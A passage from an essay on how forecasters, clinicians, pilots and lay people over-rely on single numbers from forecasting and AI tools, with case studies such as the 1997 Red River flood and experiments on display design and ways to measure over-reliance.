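Most of the differences were statistically significant, but the one between the bulletin and the natural-avalanche model was not. *Human vs. Machine*, an earlier comparison by Techel, Helfenstein and colleagues, covered one winter and used GPS tracks from ski tours to represent slopes skied safely. It found no significant difference between the bulletin and the two models it tested.

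The comparison in the three-winter study was uneven, as Techel and colleagues acknowledge. The forecasters could see the models' output as well as field reports and recent avalanche sightings, which the models lacked. The bulletin's small lead could therefore come from better judgement, the extra reports or simply combining several sources.

The bulletin can also change the outcomes that researchers use to judge it, because people who heed a warning trigger fewer avalanches. At danger level 4, its event ratio for avalanches triggered by people fell instead of rising, probably because many skiers stayed away.

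Similar skill does not show how a forecaster weighs the map. Someone who copied the map every day would match its skill exactly, but someone who never opened it might do equally well from field reports. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what each forecaster thought before seeing the map, and what they did on days when it conflicted with other evidence. The Swiss evaluations don't separate those days from the rest.

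### Why the average instability is a poor guide

Two days can have the same average instability but very different danger. Suppose the instability model gives every place in a park a value of 0.60 on one day, and on another day gives half of them 0.30 and the other half 0.90. Both days average 0.60, but the model's threshold for an unstable layer is 0.77, so none of the park is unstable on the first day and half of it is on the second.

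Herla, Haegeli and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative module of avalanche hazard*, found that this kind of detail mattered in practice. They simulated ten winters of snow in Glacier National Park, British Columbia, using the Swiss instability model at many grid points near the treeline. They then used a classification tree to find the figures that best explained the danger ratings human forecasters had issued. The tree repeatedly splits the days by whichever figure best separates the ratings.

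The 90th percentile of instability, which only the weakest tenth of grid points exceed, best identified days of low danger. On other days, the share of unstable points mattered most, followed by the depth of the weak layers. When most points were unstable and even the shallower weak layers were at least 35 cm down, forecasters almost always rated the danger "considerable" or "high". The stability of the safest points made no clear difference, which makes sense because a skier needs to cross only one weak slope to start an avalanche.

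This is evidence for using several numbers instead of one, but not for using a map, because the analysis did not consider where in the park the weak points were. The researchers were explaining the forecasters' ratings, not actual avalanches, and the forecasters may not have consulted these simulations. The tree's groups were fairly mixed, with the most common rating accounting for an average of 51% of a group's days, compared with 66% when the researchers built the tree from the forecasters' own assessments of the avalanche problems.

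The forecasters' daily assessments often differed from the simulations. In February 2019, forecasters stopped warning about a buried weak layer a week after the simulated instability had fallen below the threshold at three quarters of the points. They may have been too cautious, or they may have kept the warning in place to remind the public that the weak layer was still there, as forecasters sometimes do. In March, the simulations completely missed a dangerous week when temperatures had risen above freezing. The instability model had been trained for dry snow.

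Herla and colleagues could not establish whether the forecasters or the simulations were right when the two disagreed. They suggest that forecasters use the simulations as an independent source of information, particularly when deciding whether to drop a warning about an old weak layer.

### What American storm forecasters check

American forecasters also describe tracing a surprising prediction back to the data behind it. For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024), Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters about AI products that were new to them. Nine looked at a product that gave the probability that a storm would be a supercell (a rotating thunderstorm), part of a line of storms, or disorganised, and seven looked at one that gave the probability of hail at least 2.54 cm across. Both products used the output of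 conventional weather models and made predictions up to 36 hours ahead.

The forecasters first compared the maps with how they expected storms to behave. One noticed a predicted supercell behind the leading line of storms, where they wouldn't usually expect one. They said that if they knew the product's inputs, they could look at those fields, such as the predicted tracks of rotating updrafts.

Such a check can reveal that the AI has misread the weather model. But if the weather model has put the storm in the wrong place, its updraft field will be wrong too and will still match the AI's prediction, so only observations can expose the error. At least half the forecasters considered it essential to be able to compare a product with observations, both in training and in daily work.

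Knowing the inputs could also lead forecasters to check less. Another forecaster said that if they understood how the product reached its output, "then I don't need to check all the other parameters". This is understandable, because forecasters described having far more information than they had time to read. But forecasters who skipped these checks would be using the product in place of the maps, and could miss a problem that only the maps show.

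Trust depended on experience as well as on information about the product. Three of the 16 forecasters would not rate its trustworthiness at first because they knew too little about it, and the others gave it between 2 and 8 out of 10. Statistics on its past accuracy increased trust for 14 of them, but some said they would trust a new tool only after using it several times themselves. One said experienced forecasters learn which model does best in which kind of weather. Another knew the weaknesses of a favourite model and adjusted for them. A forecaster with this knowledge has a rough idea of the error around a prediction even if the screen doesn't show it. Cains and colleagues did not test whether this knowledge was accurate.

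Four of the seven people who saw the hail product trusted it more after learning that it agreed well with the forecast from the Storm Prediction Center, a specialist office of the weather service. However, the two forecasts may have drawn on some of the same weather models.

*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combined these interviews with 13 more about coastal fog. The 29 forecasters were tentatively open to AI, and the label "AI" did not put them off, though some worried that AI would replace them. Others cared little how developers had built a tool as long as it was accurate and helped them do their job.

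These forecasters were all discussing prototypes, and none had to issue a real warning while a product was wrong. The interviews concerned storms and fog and ended in July 2023, so they can't show how hurricane or flood forecasters now use AI, including newer models that predict the global atmosphere directly from data.

### The fear that forecasters would just pass on the number

The weather service had a similar debate about statistical forecasts half a century ago. *Forecasting local weather by means of model output statistics* (Klein and Glahn, 1974) described a technique for turning a weather model's output into a forecast for one place. The technique uses past cases to relate the model's predictions to the weather that followed there. For example, if the model has usually been two degrees too warm at a valley airport on clear nights, the technique corrects for that. A local forecaster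 receives a temperature for the airport and could publish it without looking at a weather map.

Concern about forecasters' role was older than the technique. *The Man-Machine Mix in Applied Weather Forecasting in the 1970s* (Snellman, 1969) is a conference talk that was published because forecasters were interested in, and in some cases concerned about, what people and machines would each do in the coming decade. By 1977, Snellman was warning of "meteorological cancer", meaning that forecasters would stop analysing the weather and just relay what the computer produced. He objected to how people might use automated guidance, not to automation itself.

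This was a warning from an experienced observer, not a measurement of how often forecasters copied the guidance. Copying it is reasonable when the forecaster has nothing to add, but it becomes over-reliance when the maps show something the equation can't account for, such as a cold front moving faster than the model predicted.

Forecasters can probably improve most on a point prediction in unusual weather, because the equation behind it was fitted to few similar cases. Copying the prediction out of habit, after months of good forecasts, could also do the most harm in these conditions.

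### A flood forecast of 49 feet

The Red River flood of 1997 shows what can happen when the people who have to act receive only a number. The river runs between Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. According to *Forecasting Methodology*, part of the National Weather Service's official assessment, the agency's late-February flood outlook gave two possible peak levels for each location, one assuming no more rain or snow and the other assuming a normal amount. The higher figure for East Grand Forks was 49 feet, but the river reached 54.35 feet in April.

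The National Weather Service's *Executive Summary* puts the damage at about $4 billion, including $3.6 billion in and around the two towns. The outlook was much more accurate elsewhere on the river, where the peaks were within one or two feet of the predicted levels.

The higher of the two figures in the outlook was close to a median. At East Grand Forks, the river had equalled or exceeded it in six of the 12 years with an outlook, counting 1997. But many people took the two figures as a minimum and a maximum, according to the National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*. Assuming that a hurricane can't leave the forecast cone is a similar mistake.

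Repetition made the number seem more certain. The agency predicted 49 feet in February and again in March. It kept citing that figure after a blizzard in early April, while its staff worked out how much water the new snow would add. People also found the number reassuring because it was only 0.2 feet above the 1979 record, and the city had survived that flood.

The first proper forecast of the peak, on 14 April, was 50 feet. The agency then raised it in steps of half a foot to a foot, until it reached 54 feet on the evening of 18 April. Each time, the people building emergency levees prepared to add "just one more foot". By the end, it was too late to move workers and materials to protect critical buildings or higher neighbourhoods.

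Some of the people the survey team interviewed treated the forecast as a limit and others thought it was certain, but a third group allowed for an error of between 2% and 10%. On a forecast of 50 feet, a 2% margin gives 51 feet and a 10% margin gives 55, which would have been just enough. The assessment doesn't report how many people held each view. A National Weather Service timeline records that on 16 April, when the forecast was still 50 feet, the US Army Corps of Engineers alerted its construction staff to raise the levees to 54 feet, which was about four inches too low.

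The main problem was in converting the flow of water into a height. Forecasters use a rating curve for this, which relates the two on the basis of past measurements. The 1997 flood went beyond those measurements, so the software extended the curve mathematically. A later analysis attributed about 3.8 feet of error to the following causes:

| Cause | Error |
|---|---|
| Effects of the river's very gentle slope | 2.0 feet |
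| Bridges | 0.8 feet |
| A peak in the flow that the model missed | 0.4 feet |
| Unexplained | 0.6 feet |

The curve also gave only one height for each flow, so the forecasters' single figure left out the variation in the records. At 30,000 cubic feet per second, the river had been anywhere between 36 and 40 feet high, depending partly on ice and debris.

A flood map based on 49 feet would have repeated the same error on every street. The assessment recommended forecasting the probability of different peak levels and mapping the probability of flooding. This would have corrected the idea that 49 feet was a maximum. But an ensemble that varied only the weather would have used the same faulty curve in every run, so its whole range could have been too low.

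The forecast's users also disagreed about what they wanted instead. Morss and Wahl (2007), in *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction*, identify a trade-off in the case between the desire for certainty and the risk of missing an event. Some users told the survey team they wanted a single best estimate, and others wanted a full set of probabilities. Some would accept a range only if it was narrow, such as two feet, which would have been little help at Grand Forks. Others liked the idea of a range but said they would use only the highest value.

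## Which design measures improve these decisions?

Users of the Red River forecast asked for opposite changes to it, so a designer couldn't have found the best display by asking them what they wanted. Experiments can instead compare displays by the decisions people make with them. Six measures might stop people from leaning too heavily on one number, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Measure | Main evidence |
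|---|---|
| Put the number at its place on the map | Experiment with lay people |
| Show several percentiles or regional values | Recommended from analyses of forecasts and treatment plans |
| Show the range of error | Experiments with lay people |
| Ask for the person's own judgement first | Experiments with experts and with lay people |
| Give information without a recommendation | Experiments with experts |
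| Train the users | Recommended |

### Putting the number at its place

A depth printed beside the hospital on a flood map is easier to check than the same depth in a list, because users can compare it with the river and the streets around it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone.

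Liu, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, compared two ways of showing information at its place. They gave 32 people aged 18 to 28 an augmented-reality headset and 20 seconds to choose the quickest of four coffee machines in a two-storey building. The time to get a coffee was

time in seconds = walking distance in metres + 15 × number of people in the queue

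A machine 40 metres away with one person waiting (55 seconds) was better than one 20 metres away with three people waiting (65 seconds).

One display was a flat floor plan with the queue marked at each machine. The other, an "X-ray" view, showed the machines and queues through the walls, at life size and in their real positions. In half the trials, a simulated AI also suggested a machine. Of every eight suggestions, five were the best choice, two were mediocre and one was the worst. Participants scored 1 for choosing the best machine, 0.5 for a mediocre one and 0 for the worst.

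| | Flat map | X-ray view |
|---|---|---|
| Median score without the AI | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Median score with the AI | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of three | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| Suggestions rejected for a worse machine, per eight trials | 0.84 | 1.63 |
| Average decision time with the AI | 12.1 seconds | 13.0 seconds |
| Median rate of pointing to the wrong place afterwards | 8% | 0% |

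Accepting every AI suggestion would have scored 0.75, which is higher than a typical user of the X-ray view scored. Liu and colleagues conclude that the main problem was over-reliance, because people accepted wrong suggestions more often than they would have by chance. But under-reliance rose by about as much, so the X-ray view seems to have made it harder to tell good suggestions from bad ones. In that view, a machine just behind a wall looked close even when the walk to it was long, and the figures in a queue hid one another.

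With the flat map, 22 of the 32 participants said they chose a machine before looking at the AI's suggestion, but with the X-ray view they often started from the suggestion.

The X-ray view was better at showing people where their chosen machine was. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that a headset should let people switch between the two displays. A flat map would suit choosing an evacuation route, and an overlay might then help people follow it. Both displays showed the queue at its location, so the study can't show whether either is better than a plain list of distances and queue lengths.

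### Several values in place of one

An average for a whole town can hide a badly flooded district, but separate figures for each district would reveal it. The 90th percentile of snow instability and the radiotherapy pass rate in the tumour area can likewise reveal problems that a single overall figure hides. Analyses of existing data show that these measures contain useful information, but not that people make better decisions when they see them.

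More figures also mean more chances of a false alarm. Suppose a tool has a separate alarm for each of ten districts, and each has a 5% chance of going off wrongly on a given day. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

In practice the errors would tend to occur together, which would lower this figure. Even so, it would be sensible to limit alarms to places where somebody would act on them and let users look up the other figures.

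### Showing the range of error

A range can show that the true value could reach the danger level. Seeing this seemed to make users of the air-quality maps more cautious, but it did not necessarily improve their decisions.

The most useful range depends on the decision. A range covering the middle 50% of forecasts leaves 25% above its upper edge, while one covering the middle 95% leaves 2.5%. Someone who acts whenever the range crosses the danger line will therefore act much more often with the wider range.

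*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) used a 50% band in three experiments with about 920 lay people. Participants saw line charts of wind speed, not maps, and decided whether to cut the power before the wind passed 50 mph and risked starting a fire. The payoffs were the same as in the Sandia wildfire game, so cutting the power was worthwhile when the risk was above 35%. The band touched the 50 mph line at a risk of about 25%, so cutting the power only when the band clearly crossed the line gave the best decision at every risk level tested.

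In the first experiment, a note on the chart saying that the forecasters had low confidence made people more likely to cut the power at a 25% risk and less likely to do so at 50% and 75%. All three changes were in the less profitable direction, because the payoffs depended on the risk shown on the chart, not on the note. A note saying that confidence was high made little difference. In real forecasting, a low-confidence note might deserve more weight, since low confidence can mean that the band is too narrow.

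The other two experiments expressed confidence through icons, or through the colour, transparency or outline of the band. Most of these formats worked about as well as words. Every chart had a band, so the experiments can't show how much the band itself helped. Fygenson and colleagues also cite a study in which experienced grid operators responded to different displays much as lay people did, though the operators tolerated less risk.

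A band can also hide how the forecasts are distributed. In *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 440 lay people looked at line charts of temperature forecasts from climate models, which showed 22 separate forecasts, nine of them, or one or two bands. People who saw all 22 lines were generally best at recognising the distribution, while those who saw bands tended to assume that most forecasts lay near the middle. Flood forecasts might instead form two groups, depending on whether a levee holds.

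Zou and colleagues also drew the possible answers as lines, which may have favoured people who had seen lines. When the researchers drew the answers as dots for a single year, those people's advantage was less consistent. In a second experiment, making some lines thinner or fainter didn't generally stop people from recognising the pattern. But when the outermost lines were faint, people were more likely to choose a lower value as the realistic upper limit. The researchers measured what people saw in the charts and did not ask them to make a decision.

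### Asking for the person's own judgement first

Having people record a provisional answer before they see the tool's output is meant to prevent them from anchoring on it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's output from the start, and the other recorded provisional answers before seeing it.

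Radiologists who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's output rarely changed that answer. They agreed with the AI less often than those who saw its output from the start, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the AI less useful, but took no longer. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so ignoring it lowered their accuracy. However, seeing its output from the start improved accuracy only slightly, because the radiologists then followed more of its mistakes. For life-threatening findings, it made little difference whether they saw the output before or after answering.

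In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked lay people to judge invented criminal cases. Those who saw a wrong AI assessment before giving their own judgement were less accurate than those who saw it afterwards. Part of this difference follows directly from the order, because the second group couldn't be misled by an assessment they had not yet seen.

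*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians, found some evidence for the opposite order. Clinicians averaged 75% on diagnostic cases with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted an AI after forming their own opinion, and 85% when they consulted it first. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant overall, but clinicians who consulted the AI first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone averaged 87%, so clinicians who kept their own first answer were more likely to lower their score than raise it.

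Asking people to make their own judgment before they see the tool's advice weakens the influence of good and bad advice alike. So it is most useful when people can often get the right answer in the cases where the tool fails. It may also fail to reduce bias. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three measures designed to make people think for themselves did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations.

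### Information without a recommendation

A tool can also gather and highlight the relevant facts but leave the choice to the user. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 32 professional airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to choose an airport to divert to when an engine failed, when a passenger had a heart attack, and when their destination closed. All of them had a map and a table of nearby airports with details such as weather and remaining fuel.

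The researchers compared four versions of the tool, with eight pilots using each. One version recommended up to three airports once the emergency began. Another provided "continuous support" by highlighting possible problems at each airport throughout the flight, but it recommended none. A third did both, and the fourth did neither.

The main test of over-reliance was the closure of Hamburg airport. The tool recommended Hanover, but many other flights to Hamburg would also divert there, and the tool did not consider traffic. The researchers counted pilots as over-relying if they chose Hanover without considering the extra traffic.

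| | Neither | Recommendation | Continuous support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Time saved after the engine failure, compared with neither | – | 85 seconds | 99 seconds | 119 seconds |

Recommendations clearly increased over-reliance compared with the plain version. The advantage of continuous support over recommendations is much less certain, because the difference was only two pilots. Highlights can also work like recommendations. When the tool marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red, some pilots leaned towards Hanover even though they knew the Berlin runways were safe.

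Pilots who had both highlights and recommendations decided fastest after the engine failure. In the heart-attack case, they decided 82 seconds faster than pilots who had only recommendations, though the evidence is weaker. Many had already used the highlights to plan for an urgent landing in Casablanca, and the recommendation then confirmed their plan. Pilots without such a plan had to check the recommendation first.

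Information alone worked less well in emergency medicine. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied 35 doctors and other providers from six American health systems. The participants listened to reports, based on real cases, about 12 injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each report lasted about a minute and a half, and participants had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide.

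Participants had no help with some cases. For others, a screen collected the findings as the report went on and highlighted abnormal ones. For a third set, the screen also showed a recommendation at the end of the report. A quarter of these recommendations were deliberately wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information only, against no help | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
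| Information and recommendation, against no help | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendation, against information only | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the first option in the comparison did better. Only the second result was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that adding a recommendation is better than giving information alone. The type of help made no measurable difference to how long people took.

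The recommendations may not explain the whole improvement. In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, the participant had moved on before it appeared. Final answers given while the report was still playing were right 64% of the time in this condition and 55% with information only, although the two screens looked the same until the report ended. The 64% is slightly inflated because it excludes people who corrected a wrong answer after seeing the recommendation. Wrong recommendations did little harm. Only two decisions changed from right to wrong after one appeared, perhaps because most people had already reached an answer.

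Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, give another reason not to assume that vaguer advice is safer. They asked 228 American critical care physicians to treat difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose the best treatment in 56.3% of cases when the AI recommended one treatment, 47.9% when it listed options to consider, and 42.9% when it listed options to avoid. Without advice, they chose it in 47.1% of cases, which did not differ significantly from any of the other three results.

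The single recommendations were often poor. Physicians who always followed them would have chosen the best treatment only 31.8% of the time. When the recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a treatment close to it, such as one with a little more fluid, and this was often better. A few said the advice made them think harder about the patient. Sivaraman and colleagues had no group that received only organised information, so their results concern the form of the advice.

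The results from the pilots and the trauma providers suggest that tools should give people information first and a recommendation later. The pilots who had both kinds of help could plan before they saw a recommendation, and most of the trauma providers had already decided.

### Training

Training could teach people what a number leaves out and when to look at the map. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* proposes that medical students interpret a case and list possible diagnoses before they consult an AI. The paper presents this as a concept and does not test it.

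A short explanation is unlikely to be enough, since it didn't stop students from treating the edge of the hurricane cone as a boundary. Regular use may help more. Nine of the pilots said continuous support would help them get to know the system, and some thought this would make it easier to use in an emergency. Practice takes staff time, and it would need to include cases where the number is reassuring but the map is not.

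### A redesigned flood display

The flood tool can combine these measures for the town with ten districts and one hospital, where evacuating means a loss of 2 and staying through a flood means a loss of 10. The tool now opens with "10% of the area floods" and a map of average depths. Suppose an ensemble of 50 runs gives a middle estimate of 0.2 metres of water at the hospital. The hospital's ground floor floods at 0.4 metres, and the water is deeper than that in 15 of the 50 runs.

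| Stage | What the hospital manager sees |
|---|---|
| First | A flat street map with the hospital marked. Beside it: "Floods at 0.4 m. Middle estimate 0.2 m. One chance in five of more than 0.6 m." The latest river level is also shown. The manager taps "evacuate", "stay" or "unsure". |
| Second | "30% chance of flooding. Evacuation limit: 20%. Recommendation: evacuate." Below this is a list of what the model leaves out, such as blocked drains. |
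| On demand | Depths in the other districts, maps from individual runs, and the forecasters' confidence with their reasons. |

The "one chance in five" matches the hospital's evacuation threshold of 20%. If the depth with a 20% chance of being exceeded is above the hospital's floor level, the chance of flooding must be more than 20%. Here that depth is 0.6 metres and the floor level is 0.4 metres, so the manager should evacuate. With a 30% chance of flooding, staying has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, compared with 2 for evacuating. A manager who saw only the middle estimate would probably stay.

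The river level is on the first screen because all 50 runs could share the same error, as they would have at Grand Forks. The list of omissions is there because the pilots' tool left out traffic without making this clear. Someone sending pumps to the whole town would need a different first screen, showing the total number of flooded districts.

This combination is untested, and most of the evidence behind it comes from other tasks.

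### Overload, time pressure and slower work

Extra information can overwhelm people. Six of the 32 pilots complained that the table of airports contained too much at once, although 30 valued the quick overview. In the sepsis study, some physicians found it frustrating to receive several conflicting options. The first flood screen therefore covers only one place, and the individual runs appear later.

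Time pressure is a stronger objection to asking for the manager's own judgement first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave nearly as much weight to an AI's advice as to their own first assessment, and the advice influenced them more under time pressure. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment in which lay people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation first. If the water could arrive before an evacuation is complete, the flood tool should not ask for the manager's provisional answer and should show the first two stages together. The manager could still make a plan days earlier, when heavy rain is first forecast, much as the pilots did during normal flight.

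The measures don't always slow people down. The veterinary radiologists took no longer when they had to answer first, and the pilots were no slower with continuous support than with recommendations. But Fogliato and colleagues cite other designs that did add time, such as making people wait for the AI's answer. Decision times also leave out preparation. Somebody would have to measure the hospital's floor level, agree on the cost of an evacuation and keep both figures up to date. If the floor level were entered as 0.7 metres instead of 0.4, the first screen would wrongly suggest that the hospital could stay open.

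## How can one test whether people rely too much on the number?

A direct comparison of the number and the map needs three groups of people deciding about the same cases. One group sees only the number, one sees only the map, and one sees both. A test of the flood display should add a fourth group that works without the tool. Every group should also get ordinary information, such as the latest river level, because the fourth group could otherwise only guess. A hospital could test a perfusion map and its volumes in the same way.

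Comparing people who see both outputs with people who see only the map gives the most direct evidence of over-reliance on the number. An ideal user can't do worse with both outputs than with the map alone. If real managers do worse, and their extra mistakes are staying when the map marks the hospital, they are probably taking false reassurance from the number. If their extra mistakes are needless evacuations, clutter or confusion is a more likely cause.

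### Which cases to include

In the flood example, the number is "10% of the area floods" and the map marks one of ten districts. The test needs all four combinations of right and wrong:

| Number | Map | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | One district floods, and the map marks it. |
| Right | Wrong | One district floods, but the map marks another. |
| Wrong | Right | The map correctly marks three districts, but the percentage comes from an earlier run. |
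| Wrong | Wrong | A levee fails that the model assumed would hold, and half the town floods. |

Tools usually calculate the number from the map, so the two mixed rows are less common. A map that marks the wrong places can still give the right total, as with the Philips setting that matched the median stroke volume but marked mostly the wrong tissue. For the number to be wrong when the map is right, there must be a fault between the two, such as an outdated number.

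In some of the cases where both are right, the hospital's district should be the one marked, because even a correct number is a poor guide to the decision there. Each faulty case also needs a clue that a competent person could notice, such as a river level above the top of the levee. Otherwise people would score badly for missing errors that nobody could have caught.

### Using the same people in every condition

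Specialists are expensive, so it helps if each person works in all four conditions. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) did this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, with 227 radiologists and the records of 324 patients. The radiologists saw each chest X-ray either alone or with an AI model's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both.

In one version of the experiment, radiologists assessed the same 60 patients in every condition, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. The gap seems to have been long enough, because their answers moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. This version would suit the flood tool because it gives the tester an unaided answer from the same person on the same case. The tester doesn't have to ask for that answer just before the tool's output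 appears, and asking then would change how people use the tool.

### Why average accuracy hides the failures

On average, the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists' answers did shift towards the AI's predictions, but a hospital that saw only the average result might conclude that they had ignored the AI. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was highly confident and got worse when it was uncertain.

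As in the mammography calculation, an average can also improve while people do much worse on the cases the tool gets wrong. It barely changes even if those failures become far more severe. Suppose a tool makes people's judgements 60% better in 19 cases out of 20 and 110% worse in the twentieth. The average gain is

0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 110 = 51.5%

If judgements in the twentieth case were 200% worse, the average gain would still be 47%.

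Studies therefore need to report results separately for each kind of case. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) gives separate results for cases in which the AI was inaccurate. Clinicians chose the right treatment in 62% of those cases on their own and in 50% with the AI.

### The Ohio State study

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods ran a test similar to the four-group design and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past patients and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

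Everyone saw a chart of the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw a percentage from an AI model that predicts emergencies, annotations marking the relevant data on the chart, both, or neither.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

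A fall of more than 100% is possible because the measure is evidently the gap in concern between the two kinds of patient. Suppose people without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for stable patients, a gap of 3 points. A 100% fall would close the gap, and a 120% fall would make it −0.6, meaning that people worry more about the stable patients than about the emergencies.

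Adding annotations to the percentage made no significant difference, even when the prediction was wrong and the annotations did not support it. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of the percentage, but weaker. The algorithm also performed poorly on some cases that participants found easy without it, so they were following it on cases where they least needed help.

This is some of the closest evidence that people rely on a number even when richer information is beside it. But the annotations were on a chart of one patient's data, not on a map, and the percentage appeared in a solid red bar. A plainer number might have had less influence. Nearly all the participants were students, there were only ten cases, and a rating of concern is not a decision about treatment. The two main results also describe the extremes of the AI's performance.

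Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) lists two minimum requirements that the team draws from the study. Developers should test people and AI together, and the tests should include cases in which the AI performs well, moderately and badly.

### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

The number in the flood tool suggests an action, which is the one that would make sense if the manager knew nothing else. For "10% of the area floods", that action is to stay. The suggestion is wrong if the rest of the available information supports leaving. Then

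over-reliance rate = wrong suggestions followed ÷ wrong suggestions shown

under-reliance rate = right suggestions rejected ÷ right suggestions shown

People may rarely follow wrong advice because they judge it well or because they habitually ignore the tool, so a test has to report both how often they follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%. Both groups rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

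The over-reliance rate can't show whether the number caused the choice. If 45% of managers with both outputs stay when the map marks the hospital, and 30% of those with only the map also stay, the number accounts for only 15 percentage points. The clinicians in the selective-prediction study were wrong in 50% of the cases with inaccurate AI, but they would have been wrong in 38% of those cases without AI.

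The rate also depends heavily on what the tester divides by. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings by pathologists with AI assistance, of which the AI was wrong in 120. The final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer in 93 of these, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist's unassisted diagnosis had been wrong too. Only 12 had changed from right to wrong. At most 39 of the 120 unassisted diagnoses can have been right, so the same data give four very different rates:

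| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched a wrong output | 93 of 120 | 78% |
| Right answers changed to the AI's wrong one, among wrong outputs where the first answer was right | 12 of at most 39 | at least 31% |
| Right answers changed to the AI's wrong one, among all wrong outputs | 12 of 120 | 10% |
| Right answers changed to the AI's wrong one, among all readings | 12 of 5,264 | 0.2% |

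A developer who quoted the last figure and a critic who quoted the first would both be accurate. The second figure is the most useful for judging how easily the tool misleads someone who would otherwise have been right.

Different schemes can label the same behavior differently. Someone who starts with a wrong answer, gets wrong advice and ends up right shows "appropriate reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial under-reliance" in another, according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). Testers should therefore settle on their definitions before they see the results.

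### What switching can and can't show

If a person's first answer already agrees with the tool, nobody can tell from the final answer whether they relied on it. The switching rate therefore covers only disagreements:

switching rate = changes to the tool's answer ÷ cases where the first answer differed from the tool's

This rate doesn't show whether people switched in the right cases. Suppose a manager and a tool disagree 100 times about whether to evacuate, and the tool is right in 60 of them. A manager who switches to the tool's answer in exactly those 60 cases has a switching rate of 60% and is right every time. A manager who switches in 60 cases at random has the same rate but is right only 52 times on average, in 36 of the switches and 16 of the 40 cases where they keep their own answer.

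*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows this problem in a reanalysis of an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The participants followed the AI more often than an ideal user would have, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of their lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

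Records from daily practice are even harder to interpret, because they often don't include the answer a person would have given without the tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found that radiologists' disagreement with a tool in live use fell sharply and then levelled off, which may mean that they had learned when to trust it or that they had stopped checking.

### How much of the map's value people capture

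Counting mistakes treats a needless evacuation and a flooded hospital as equally bad. A measure based on losses avoids this. In the flood example, an ideal manager has an expected loss of 1 with the number alone and 0.5 with the imperfect map as well. If real managers who see both average 0.8, then

share captured = (1 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 40%

The general formula is

share captured = (ideal loss with the number − people's loss with both) ÷ (ideal loss with the number − ideal loss with both)

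Managers who ignore the map and always stay score zero, and ideal users score 100%. If the managers average 1.1, the share is −20%, so they would have done better to ignore the map. The 0.5 is based on a map that is right 70% of the time, so a tester who plants extra errors has to recalculate it.

In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) use a similar ratio and show why its zero point matters. They reanalysed an experiment in which people used forecasts of bus arrivals to decide when to leave for the stop. With one display, about 80% of decisions reached more than 90% of the best possible score. But someone who ignored the displays and always left at the best fixed time would have reached 90% to 96% of it. The participants also had little reason to look, because reading every forecast perfectly would have earned them less than 30 cents extra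 over 40 decisions.

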